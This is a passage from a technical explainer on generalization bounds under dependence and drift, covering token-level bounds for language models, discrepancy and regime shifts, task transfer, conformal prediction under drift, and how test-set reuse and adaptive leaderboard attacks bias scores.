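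To estimate the risk on data the learner did not choose, we have to reweight the losses. Suppose mangoes pass by as independent draws from the deployment distribution, and the app asks for the label of mango $X_t$ with probability $\pi_t(X_t)$, which may depend on the past but is never zero. Let $A_t$ be 1 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_t}{\pi_t(X_t)}\,\ell(f_{t-1}(X_t),Y_t)\;\middle|\;\text{past}\right]=R(f_{t-1}),$$

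because a mango with a one-in-ten chance of being labelled counts ten times when it is. The weighted loss minus $R(f_{t-1})$ is therefore again a martingale difference, up to sign.

For example, suppose 90% of mangoes are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 30%. The population risk is 4.8%. If the app asks about every hard mango but only one in ten easy ones, its error rate on the labelled mangoes will be about 17%. Weighting brings the estimate back to 4.8% on average, but a single weighted loss can be as large as 10. With 10,000 mangoes passing by, the Azuma–Hoeffding margin grows from 1.4 to 14 points. An inequality that uses the variance would give a much smaller margin, because losses that large are rare.

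The developer has to know the probabilities and keep them above zero. If the app never asks about green mangoes, weighting cannot recover its error on them. Likewise, if a model that takes glimpses of an image will be judged on all parts of it, the model must sometimes look at parts its rule would otherwise ignore.

### Tokens as data points

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Tokens within a document are strongly dependent, so bounds based on independence have to count each document as a single observation. A language model can have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Earlier document-level bounds were informative only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

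Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used the Azuma–Hoeffding argument to count every token. The loss on a token is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits. For a sequence of $m$ tokens, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in a countable class satisfies

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_h(X_i)\mid x_{<i}\right]\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell_h(x_i)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

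where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$ and $\Delta$ for the range of the loss. To keep this range finite, they mix the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing.

The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ comes from a union bound that gives each model $h$ a share $P(h)$ of the permitted failure probability. A model that compresses to $C$ bits gets a share of roughly $2^{-C}$, so the term adds about $0.69\,C$ inside the square root. The union bound makes the result valid even for a model chosen after seeing the data.

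Lotfi and colleagues applied the bound to LLaMA 2 models with about two bits per parameter and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bound on the loss, bits per token | Bound on the share of wrong top guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

A loss of 4.28 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens. The bound is worse for the largest model because its compressed size is ten times that of the smallest. At two bits per parameter, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.06 for 7 billion parameters and 0.20 for 70 billion.

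The left-hand side of the inequality is the loss we would expect if we kept each context in the dataset and drew its next token again, so it covers only those contexts. After "Yesterday, the weather was", the next word might be "nice" or "bad", so a model that has only memorised one continuation would have a high expected loss. But in the middle of a famous quotation the next word is almost certain, and a model could achieve a low one by memorising it.

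Lotfi and colleagues offer evidence that the bounded quantity is still informative. They approximated it for several sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the new tokens, and found that it correlated 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. But with so few models, all from one family, many quantities that improve with size would correlate strongly with accuracy. Their comparison with Markov chains is a better argument. The best bound for a chain that predicts from the last few tokens was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for the smallest GPT-2, so the bound reflects more than the statistics of short phrases.

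### Using the variance of the loss

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bound the same quantity with a martingale inequality that uses the variance, much as Bernstein's inequality does for independent data. To estimate the variance, they compare the loss on each token with the expected loss if the model's predicted probabilities were correct. They can compute this expected loss before seeing the token.

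For a model with $N$ parameters, $b$ bits per parameter, $D$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, let $\mathcal C\approx(N/D)\,b\ln2$. Their bound on the gap between expected and training loss is

$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{loss from rounding the parameters},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies. The largest term is now proportional to $\mathcal C$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$. With 20 tokens per parameter, three bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9 and the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. The total is 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), on top of a training loss of about 2. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11. With the same $\mathcal C$, the Azuma–Hoeffding term alone would be at least 2.6 nats.

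Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of models, at 20 training tokens per parameter. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding damaged it too much. For the other models, the bound tightened with size because the loss varied less and rounding did less harm. It would be tighter still for models trained on more tokens per parameter. But the bound applies to a rounded and slightly smoothed version of each model, and it covers only the contexts in the training data.

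### What it takes to cover new documents

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, bound the loss on new sequences. Their analysis assumes $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens, each from a Markov process in which the next token depends only on the last $\rho$ tokens. The expected generalisation gap is at most

$$\left(2B(1+2\rho)+\ln V\right)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,I}{2NT}},$$

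where $B$ limits the size of the model's raw outputs, $I$ is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model (how much the model reveals about its data, in nats), and $\tau$ measures how long the process takes to forget its past. If the process takes 100 times as long to forget, the same bound requires 100 times as many tokens.

The bounds of Lotfi and Finzi have no $\tau$ because they take the training contexts as given. Kavian and colleagues average over contexts the model hasn't seen, so they need training sequences that are representative of what the process can produce. Slow mixing makes the sequences less representative.

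Their bound is also far from informative for a large language model. With $B=10$, contexts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the factor in front of the square root is about 40,000 nats. A second version reduces this factor to 31 but replaces $\tau$ with the mixing time of the whole context, which can't be shorter than the context itself. In their experiments on short children's stories, longer contexts lowered both training and test loss, but training loss fell more, so the gap widened.

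Text may not mix within a document, because a document about a bar remains about a bar. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) therefore assume that every document has its own hidden context, drawn independently, which influences all its tokens. A second influence affects which words can follow which, and is the same for all documents. Learning the shared part requires many documents, while the hidden context has to be inferred from the document itself. Their bound therefore depends on both the number of documents and their length, and it covers the last token of a new document. But it holds only for text generated by their model. In real text, most words have a negligible probability in a given context, and they point out that their model can't reproduce this.

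Testing a trained language model on new documents avoids these assumptions. Each document counts as one observation, as each image did for the model that processes images in glimpses. If 10,000 documents are drawn at random from the intended source, and none has a copy in the training data, the average share of wrong top guesses per document has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

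## What can be inferred about the future when conditions drift or tasks change?

We can't infer anything about a predictor's future error from past data without assuming some link between past and future. A fairly weak assumption may be enough, for example that the last few hundred observations resemble the next one, or that a method of adapting to new tasks will keep working as well as it has so far.

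To see why some link is necessary, compare two worlds:

- In the first, soft mangoes are good and firm ones are bad, today and tomorrow.
- In the second, the same is true today, but from tomorrow soft mangoes are bad and firm ones are good.

Suppose two worlds produce data with the same distribution through today, but tomorrow every binary label in the second world is the opposite of what it is in the first. No record that ends today, however long, can distinguish the two worlds. A predictor with a 5% error rate tomorrow in the first world has a 95% error rate in the second. An error bound that holds in both worlds therefore can't be below 50% for any predictor, and a coin flip achieves 50% without any data.

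### Discrepancy

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, put the difference between past and future into the error bound as a separate term. Write $R_t(f)$ for the expected loss of a fixed predictor $f$ at step $t$, given everything seen before that step. After $n$ observations, we want to know $R_{n+1}(f)$. Give each past observation a weight $q_t$, with the weights adding up to 1. The discrepancy is

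$$\mathrm{disc}(q)=\sup_{f}\left[R_{n+1}(f)-\sum_{t=1}^n q_t\,R_t(f)\right],$$

the largest amount by which any predictor in the class will do worse on the next observation than it could be expected to do on the weighted past. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R_{n+1}(f)\le\sum_{t=1}^n q_t\,\ell(f(X_t),Y_t)+\mathrm{disc}(q)+2a+\|q\|_2\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\mathcal N(a)}{\delta}}.$$

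The sum on the right is the weighted training loss, which we can compute. The norm $\|q\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_t q_t^2}$ equals $1/\sqrt n$ for equal weights, so $1/\|q\|_2^2$ acts as an effective sample size. $\mathcal N(a)$ measures the size of the class by the expected number of predictors needed to approximate all the others to within $a$. It is a sequential complexity like those in the previous section, but averaged over the data the process is likely to produce. Thresholds on a line are too rich a class to learn under the worst process, but $\mathcal N(a)$ is only 2 when the data take two values, such as rain and sun.

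The proof applies the martingale argument to the differences between $R_t(f)$ and the observed losses, which all lie in the past. It needs neither stationarity nor mixing. Only the discrepancy depends on the future, and if it is large, the bound stays large however long the record becomes.

The discrepancy is zero for i.i.d. data, but it can also be zero for data that are far from i.i.d., because it depends on the predictors and the loss. In a simple version of one of Kuznetsov and Mohri's examples, a marker on a line moves down one place with probability $p$ and up one place otherwise. Its position is not stationary. But if every predictor in the class guesses the next position by adding a fixed amount to the current one, each predictor's expected loss is the same at every step, so the discrepancy is zero.

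The bound applies to the risk given the history that occurred. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, contrast this with the risk averaged over all possible histories, and prove that learning with the averaged risk requires mixing. For example, someone who blindly picks one of the two coins from earlier, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and flips it a hundred times can predict its next flip well, even though the sequence doesn't mix. But they can't tell from those flips how well the same predictor would have done with the other coin.

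### Recent data or more data

Suppose the mango app is fixed, and its error rate can change by at most 0.01 percentage points from one mango to the next. We estimate its error rate on the next mango by averaging its errors on the last $s$ mangoes. These are on average $(s+1)/2$ steps away from the next one, so drift biases the estimate by at most $0.0001\,(s+1)/2$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives a one-sided margin of $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2s)}$ for sampling noise at 95% confidence.

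| Mangoes used | Discrepancy, at most | Sampling margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 points | 12.2 points | 12.7 points |
| 500 | 2.5 points | 5.5 points | 8.0 points |
| 2,000 | 10.0 points | 2.7 points | 12.7 points |
| 10,000 | 50.0 points | 1.2 points | 51.2 points |

The best window holds about 530 mangoes and gives a total of 8.0 points. A record of a million mangoes would give the same total, since the older ones are best ignored. The best total is proportional to the cube root of the drift per step, so drift eight times slower only halves it. The cube root also appears in a lower bound on error. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a 1996 result by Barve and Long, who showed that for independent observations from a drifting distribution, the error of a learned yes-or-no predictor can't in general be made smaller than the order of $(d\gamma)^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and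 $\gamma$ is the most the distribution can change in one step.

It is sometimes better to weight past data by how closely the conditions match today's than by how recent the data are. Suppose today is sunny in the town whose weather usually repeats from one day to the next. Predicting rain for tomorrow then has a 90% risk of being wrong. Over the whole record this prediction fails about half the time, so equal weights leave a discrepancy of about 40 points. If we use only the days that followed a sunny day, the discrepancy is zero and we keep about half of the data, including some of the oldest. These weights depend on the observed weather, so we need a version of the bound that holds for all weights at once, which Kuznetsov and Mohri also prove.

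### Estimating the discrepancy

The definition of discrepancy contains $R_{n+1}(f)$, about which there are no data yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri therefore compare the next observation with the last $s$ and split the discrepancy in two:

$$\mathrm{disc}(q)\le\sup_f\left[\frac1s\sum_{t=n-s+1}^{n}R_t(f)-\sum_{t=1}^n q_tR_t(f)\right]+\sup_f\left[R_{n+1}(f)-\frac1s\sum_{t=n-s+1}^{n}R_t(f)\right].$$

The first bracket compares the recent past with the weighted past. We can estimate it by replacing the expected losses with observed ones, and the martingale argument limits the error this introduces. The second bracket compares the recent past with the future, and Kuznetsov and Mohri have to assume that it is small. If the distribution changes by at most $\gamma$ per step, the second bracket is at most $(s+1)\gamma/2$, as in the mango example.

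The inference from past to future rests entirely on this assumption. In the two worlds at the start of this section, the first bracket is zero for equal weights, because nothing has changed so far. The second is zero in the world that stays the same and 1 in the other, if the class contains the rule "soft mangoes are good". We could check how well each stretch of $s$ observations in the record matched the next, but applying the result to tomorrow would assume that the rate of change will stay the same.

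Kuznetsov and Mohri also use the estimate to build a forecasting method. It fits the weights and the predictor together by minimizing the weighted training loss plus the estimated discrepancy, with penalties on extreme weights and overly complex predictors.

### When the next crisis comes

Conditions may also change in jumps. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a Markov chain that switches between a calm regime and a crisis regime. Let $R_0(f)$ and $R_1(f)$ be a predictor's risks in calm and in crisis, $\pi$ the share of crisis data in training, and $p$ the probability that the next period is a crisis, given that the present one is calm. Then

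$$R_{\text{next}}(f)-R_{\text{train}}(f)=(p-\pi)\left(R_1(f)-R_0(f)\right).$$

For example, suppose a predictor errs 10% of the time in calm periods and 40% in crises. If crises make up 5% of the training data, its risk on the training mixture is 11.5%. If the probability of a crisis next period is 20%, its risk rises by $0.15\times30=4.5$ percentage points to 16%.

To get a bound for every predictor in a class, Poudel replaces the difference between the two risks by $D+\lambda$. $D$ is the largest difference between the two regimes in how often a pair of predictors from the class disagree, and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of calm and crisis risk that any one predictor achieves. With $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ for the Rademacher complexity computed from the sample, the bound is

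$$R_{\text{next}}(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\hat{\mathfrak R}+3\sqrt{\frac{(\ln(nC)+2)\ln(2/\delta)}{2ng}}+|p-\pi|\,(D+\lambda).$$

Here $g$ is the sum of the probabilities of entering and leaving a crisis, and $C$ is 1 divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime. Poudel also proves that if the training data contain no crises, no learner can guarantee an excess risk below $pD$, however large the sample. The proof again uses two worlds with the same past, which differ only in the labels of inputs that appear during crises.

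Poudel tested the penalty $|p-\pi|D$ on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. Poudel trained models on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then evaluated them on the following two years. $D$ was easy to estimate because a classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly. When Poudel set $p$ to the actual share of crisis days in the two later years, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the gap between training and later risk. When Poudel estimated $p$ from the training years instead, the correlation was 0.08, with a 95% interval that included zero.

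The correlation of 0.73 is weaker evidence than it seems. Poudel computed both risks in the gap from error rates measured in the two later years, weighting them once by the old share of crises and once by the new share. The gap therefore equals the change in share times the difference in error rates. The penalty contains the same change in share, multiplied by a $D$ that hardly varied, so a strong correlation was likely. The comparison also omits any change within a regime, such as a new crisis unlike the old ones.

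The 0.08 also has a problem, because $p$ is a forecast for the next day and the test covered two years. Suppose crises begin with probability 1% a day and end with probability 3%. After a calm day, the chance of a crisis tomorrow is 1%, but over a long period crises take up 25% of days. The natural forecast for two years would be close to 25%, and so would the share of crisis days in a long training period. That forecast would therefore imply almost no mismatch, so it couldn't be used to anticipate an unusually bad two years either.

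With these switching rates and 2,000 trading days, the square-root term in the bound is about 1.5 at 95% confidence, so the bound is vacuous even before we add the penalty. Poudel presents the framework as a way to diagnose failures after they occur and leaves forecasting the mix of regimes as an open problem.

### Drawing tasks instead of observations

So far a single predictor has faced changing data, but a learner may also meet a series of separate tasks that each need a new predictor, as when a mango grader moves to orchards that grow different varieties. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) represents a set of related tasks as an environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks. Each task is a distribution over inputs and labels. The learner draws $n$ tasks independently from the environment and then $m$ examples independently from each task.

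The learner acquires a bias from all these tasks, which here means a restricted class of predictors to choose from. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) gives the example of handwriting, where recognizing each character is one task and one way of preprocessing images can serve them all. A class that contains good predictors for enough of the training tasks is guaranteed to also contain good ones for new tasks from the same environment.

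When tasks share a bias, each can be learned from fewer examples. According to *Learning Model Bias* (2019), learning $n$ tasks together requires at most on the order of $a+b/n$ examples per task in suitable environments. We can think of $b$ as the number of examples needed to learn what the tasks have in common, which is spread across all $n$ tasks, and of $a$ as the number needed to learn what is particular to each. If $a$ were 50 and $b$ were 5,000, then, ignoring constant factors, the bound would be 5,050 examples for a single task but only 100 per task for 100 tasks.

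For predictions about new tasks, each task counts as one independent observation, however many examples it contains. Suppose a developer fixes a learning procedure and tries it on 50 new orchards drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 19 percentage points on the procedure's average error per orchard at 95% confidence, even if each orchard supplies a million mangoes.

### Tasks that depend on one another

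In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert (2015) weakened Baxter's assumption but kept the examples within each task i.i.d. They used PAC-Bayes bounds, in which the prior is a distribution over predictors that is chosen in advance.

In the first case, the tasks come from one fixed environment but may depend on one another. Their example is predicting the outcomes of chess games, where two games with the same player are dependent. The learner uses the observed tasks to find good priors for later ones. To measure the dependence, Pentina and Lampert draw a graph with a link between every two dependent tasks, then divide the tasks into groups without any links inside them. Let $w$ be the smallest number of groups needed, where a task may belong partly to several groups. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound has the form

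$$\text{expected loss on a new task}\le\text{average training loss}+\sqrt{\frac wn}\,A+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,B.$$

$A$ depends on how far the learned distribution over priors is from one chosen in advance, and $B$ depends on how far the predictors for individual tasks move from their priors. Dependence between tasks affects only the term with $A$, where $n$ tasks count as roughly $n/w$ independent ones. More examples per task shrink the term with $B$ but do not reduce the uncertainty about the environment.

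If each of 100 chess games shares a player with at most two others, $w$ is at most 3 and the games count as at least 33 independent ones. If one grandmaster plays in all 100, $w=100$ and the games count as one. The graph does not distinguish weak dependence from strong, so a series in which every task depends slightly on all the others also counts as one task. The user has to know which tasks are independent to draw the graph.

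### Learning how to transfer

In Pentina and Lampert's second case, the environment changes, and each new task may depend on the whole history. A prior that suited the old tasks may be useless for the next. The learner instead looks for a good transfer algorithm, which takes the examples from the previous and current tasks and returns a predictor for the current one.

Write $r_i(A)$ for the risk on task $i$ of the predictor that transfer algorithm $A$ returns. Pentina and Lampert assume that each algorithm has a constant $r(A)$ such that

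$$\mathbb E\left[r_i(A)\mid\text{all tasks up to }i-2\right]=r(A)\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ up to } n+1.$$

The tasks may change, but the expected quality of each transfer algorithm must stay the same. Under this assumption, the differences $r(A)-r_i(A)$ for even $i$ behave as martingale differences, and so do those for odd $i$. The proof treats the two sets separately because neighbouring steps share a task. It bounds $r(A)$ averaged over the learned distribution of transfer algorithms. One part of the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ and another like $1/\sqrt m$, as before, but no dependence factor $w$ appears because the assumption already limits the effect of the history.

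Their example uses a set of points in the plane that rotates by 30 degrees from each task to the next. Each transfer algorithm rotates the previous examples by some angle and trains on them together with the current ones. With 10 examples per task and between 2 and 11 tasks, the average error on the next task was 15.0% without transfer, 14.2% with the angle learned by minimizing the bound, and 13.5% with the correct angle. The learned angle therefore reduced the error about half as much as the correct angle did, in a case built to satisfy the assumption.

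If the labels of mangoes flip every day, this learner can do well, because "reverse yesterday's labels" works equally well each day. If the labels flip for the first time tomorrow, the assumption is false at step $n+1$ and the guarantee fails. The bound also covers only the next task, so it doesn't limit how much the learner forgets about earlier ones.

### Prediction intervals under drift

Conformal prediction gives intervals with 90% coverage when the calibration points and the next point are exchangeable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage is lost when they aren't. Suppose a model predicts the price at each mango sale, and the score of a sale is the size of the model's error. Give past sale $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and the next sale a weight of 1, then divide by the total to get $\tilde w_i=w_i/(1+\sum_j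 w_j)$. The method treats the next sale's unknown score as infinite and finds the smallest cut-off such that scores up to it carry 90% of the weight. The interval is the predicted price plus or minus this cut-off. Then

$$\Pr\left(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\right)\ge 0.9-\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(S,S^{(i)}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sequence of all $n+1$ true scores and $S^{(i)}$ is the same sequence with the next sale and sale $i$ swapped before computing the scores. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

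To see why, choose one of the $n+1$ positions at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. At most 10% of the weight can lie on scores above the cut-off, so the score at the chosen position exceeds it with probability at most 10%. If swapping the next sale into that position hardly changes the distribution of the sequence, almost the same limit applies to the next sale. The limit rises by at most the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, averaged over positions using the same weights.

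If the data are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, so the weights do not reduce coverage. For independent but drifting data, coverage falls by at most $2\sum_i\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_i,Z_{n+1})$, where $Z_i$ is sale $i$. Suppose the distribution changes by at most 0.0001 per sale and there are 1,000 past sales. With equal weights, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 80%. If each sale gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the guarantee rises to 88%, but the effective sample size falls to about 200. With a factor below 0.9, the next sale has more than 10% of the weight, so the interval has to include every possible price.

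In records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while Barber and colleagues' weighted intervals stayed close to it. The formula can't guarantee this in advance, because nobody knows the distances. Barber and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, we can't tell whether drift will make coverage too low or too high. If errors grow more variable over time, intervals based on old scores will be too narrow.

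The weights must also be fixed before seeing the data. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) examines weights chosen from the data. The distances must then be conditional on the chosen weights, and they can't be computed from a single stream. In a test on weather data, an earlier version of the method had 96.6% coverage, but for 65.1% of the steps its guaranteed coverage was at most 65%, minus further losses.

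Stronger assumptions about the form of the drift can restore the full guarantee. If only the distribution of inputs changes, and we know the ratio of each kind of input's new frequency to its old one, weighting calibration points by that ratio gives valid coverage. For example, if half of the calibration photographs show mangoes at dusk and all future ones will, the dusk photographs get weight 2 and the others get weight 0. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends this approach to some cases where the relation between inputs and labels also changes in an assumed way.

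### Adjusting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, reach the right average coverage on any sequence whatever. Their method needs to learn the true answer after each prediction. It keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which it uses in place of the target $\alpha=0.1$ when it computes the interval. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the interval at step $t$ misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. The update is

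$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-e_t).$$

After a miss, $\alpha_t$ falls by $0.9\eta$ and the next interval tends to be wider. After a hit, $\alpha_t$ rises by $0.1\eta$ and the next interval tends to be narrower.

The proof takes two steps. If $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and $\alpha_t$ goes back up. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the method returns no answers, so it must miss and $\alpha_t$ goes back down. It therefore always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

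$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{T\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.005$, the value Gibbs and Candès use, and $\alpha_1=0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$, so the average miss rate is within 18.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 1.81 after 10,000.

This doesn't contradict the example of the two worlds, because the method makes no prediction about how accurate the model will be. It only compensates for past misses, which it can always do by returning every possible answer. A useless rule that returns every possible answer nine times and then none, over and over, also has 90% coverage on any sequence.

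The guarantee implies very little about any one moment. Suppose conditions change so abruptly that every new error is larger than all the old ones, and the method keeps using the old scores for calibration. Starting from $\alpha_t=0.1$, it misses 23 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero. From then on, it covers the truth only when its prediction set includes every possible answer. A larger $\eta$ shortens the run of misses but makes the intervals fluctuate more.

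In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. With a fixed $\alpha$, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if misses were independent. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), proves bounds for shorter stretches that don't require knowing how fast the distribution shifts. To derive coverage at a given moment from these bounds, it assumes that coverage changes smoothly with $\alpha_t$.

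### The price of a tight average

Keeping average coverage close to its target can make coverage worse at individual steps, even on i.i.d. data. A perfect method would miss with probability exactly 10% at every step, so after ten million steps its total number of misses would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 950. The adaptive method with $\eta=0.005$ always keeps the total within 181 of its target, so it has to cancel out chance runs of hits and misses by making some intervals too narrow and others too wide.

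Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculated how much of this is unavoidable. They require the average miss rate after $T$ steps to lie within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every sequence, where $\kappa$ is a constant and a larger $\beta$ is stricter. On i.i.d. data, they then add up how far the coverage at each step, given the past, is from 90%. The smallest total that any method can guarantee is of order

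$$T^{\max(1/2,\,\beta)}.$$

Ordinary conformal prediction has a total deviation of order $\sqrt T$ on i.i.d. data but no protection on other sequences. For $\beta$ up to $1/2$, a method can therefore have that protection without a worse rate. Above $1/2$, the stricter limit on the average necessarily makes individual steps less accurate. With a constant step size, the adaptive method satisfies the limit for $\beta=1$, where the unavoidable total grows in proportion to $T$, so the typical deviation at each step doesn't shrink as more i.i.d. data arrive.

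Shrinking the step size over time helps, but it doesn't achieve the best possible rate. For a version of the adaptive method that adjusts the cut-off directly, Gui and colleagues found a total of order $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$ for $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta=1/2$ this is $T^{3/4}$, compared with the achievable $T^{1/2}$. They reach the best rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the running total of misses would otherwise break the limit.

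## What does repeated use of one test set do to the error bound?

Repeated use of a test set widens the margin of error only slightly if developers choose all their models before seeing any score. If they use earlier scores to design later models, the usual margin no longer holds, and keeping the margin of error as small may take a much larger test set. The loss of precision depends on how much developers learn about the test set, so whoever runs the test can limit this loss by restricting feedback.

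### How a score makes the next model depend on the test set

Suppose the developer of the mango app scores versions A and B on the same 10,000 photographs, then builds a third version from whichever did better. The third version now depends on the photographs through the two scores. If A beat B, the test set probably has more than the usual share of photographs that A gets right and B gets wrong. Given that result, the photographs are no longer i.i.d. draws from the deployment distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor doesn't apply to the third version. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this happens even when the test set is hidden and no test example has leaked into the training data.

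Reusing the test set does little harm in this example because the developer could have written down both possible third versions before the test. A union bound over A, B and those two versions gives a valid margin of 1.6 percentage points. The harm becomes serious when the scores could lead to a huge number of different models.

### Selection, repetition and adaptation

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three reasons why a developer may adopt a change that is no real improvement:

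- **Selection within a round.** The best of several candidates is likely to be one whose score was lucky.
- **Repeated testing.** If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, 20 independent tests of useless changes will pass at least one with probability 64%.
- **Adaptation.** Later candidates depend on earlier results from the same test set.

The first two would occur even with a fresh test set in every round. Ordinary corrections handle them by counting tests. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the permitted failure probability by the number of tests, which applies the union bound again. This correction doesn't account for adaptation, because the tests developers run may be a tiny fraction of those they would have run if the scores had been different.

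### The majority-vote attack

Suppose a competition has 10,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, each decided by a fair coin. Nobody can predict such labels, so every model's true accuracy is 50%. A competitor submits 400 random answer sheets and sees each score. The competitor then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, and takes the majority answer of the 400 sheets for each label. This final sheet scores about 56%.

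To see why, note that a random sheet's score has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.5 percentage points for $n=10{,}000$. After the reversals every sheet is at or above 50%, and the average is about 50.4%. Each sheet therefore gives a very weak hint about each label. The sheets are independent of one another given the labels, so a majority vote adds the hints up. For $k$ sheets, with $k$ well below $n$, the final score is about

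$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn}.$$

| Random sheets submitted | Score of the majority sheet | True accuracy | Margin for as many models chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 50% | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 56% | 50% | 2.2 points |
| 2,500 | 65% | 50% | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% | 2.5 points |

Selection and repetition can't account for this, because the best of 400 random sheets would score only about 51.5%, well inside the margin. The competitor could also have written all 400 sheets before the competition opened, so the whole effect comes from a single adaptive step at the end. The union bound fails because the last sheet could have been any of up to $2^{400}$, depending on which earlier sheets scored below half.

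*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. Blum and Hardt simulated it on the scoring system used by Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attack steadily improved the public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but this would hinder the attack only with more than ten billion labels, because the attack works with scores accurate to about $1/\sqrt n$.

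Deliberately overfitting a test set is harder when the problem has more classes. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that with $m$ classes the worst possible bias is at most of order $\max\{\sqrt{k\log n/(mn)},\, k/n\}$, up to further logarithmic factors.

### The same error without an attacker

A common way of building models can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables, none related to the yes-or-no label. The analyst keeps a variable only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then combines the chosen variables in a simple vote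 and measures its accuracy on the same test set.

With 500 variables, the vote scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. About 500 of the 10,000 variables would pass the double check by luck, and each has a small accidental correlation with the test labels. The vote adds up these correlations, as the majority sheet does. The training and test scores agree, so the usual sign of overfitting is missing. Cross-validation would not have helped, since the analyst would still have used the same data to check the variables and to score the final model.

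### How large must the test set be?

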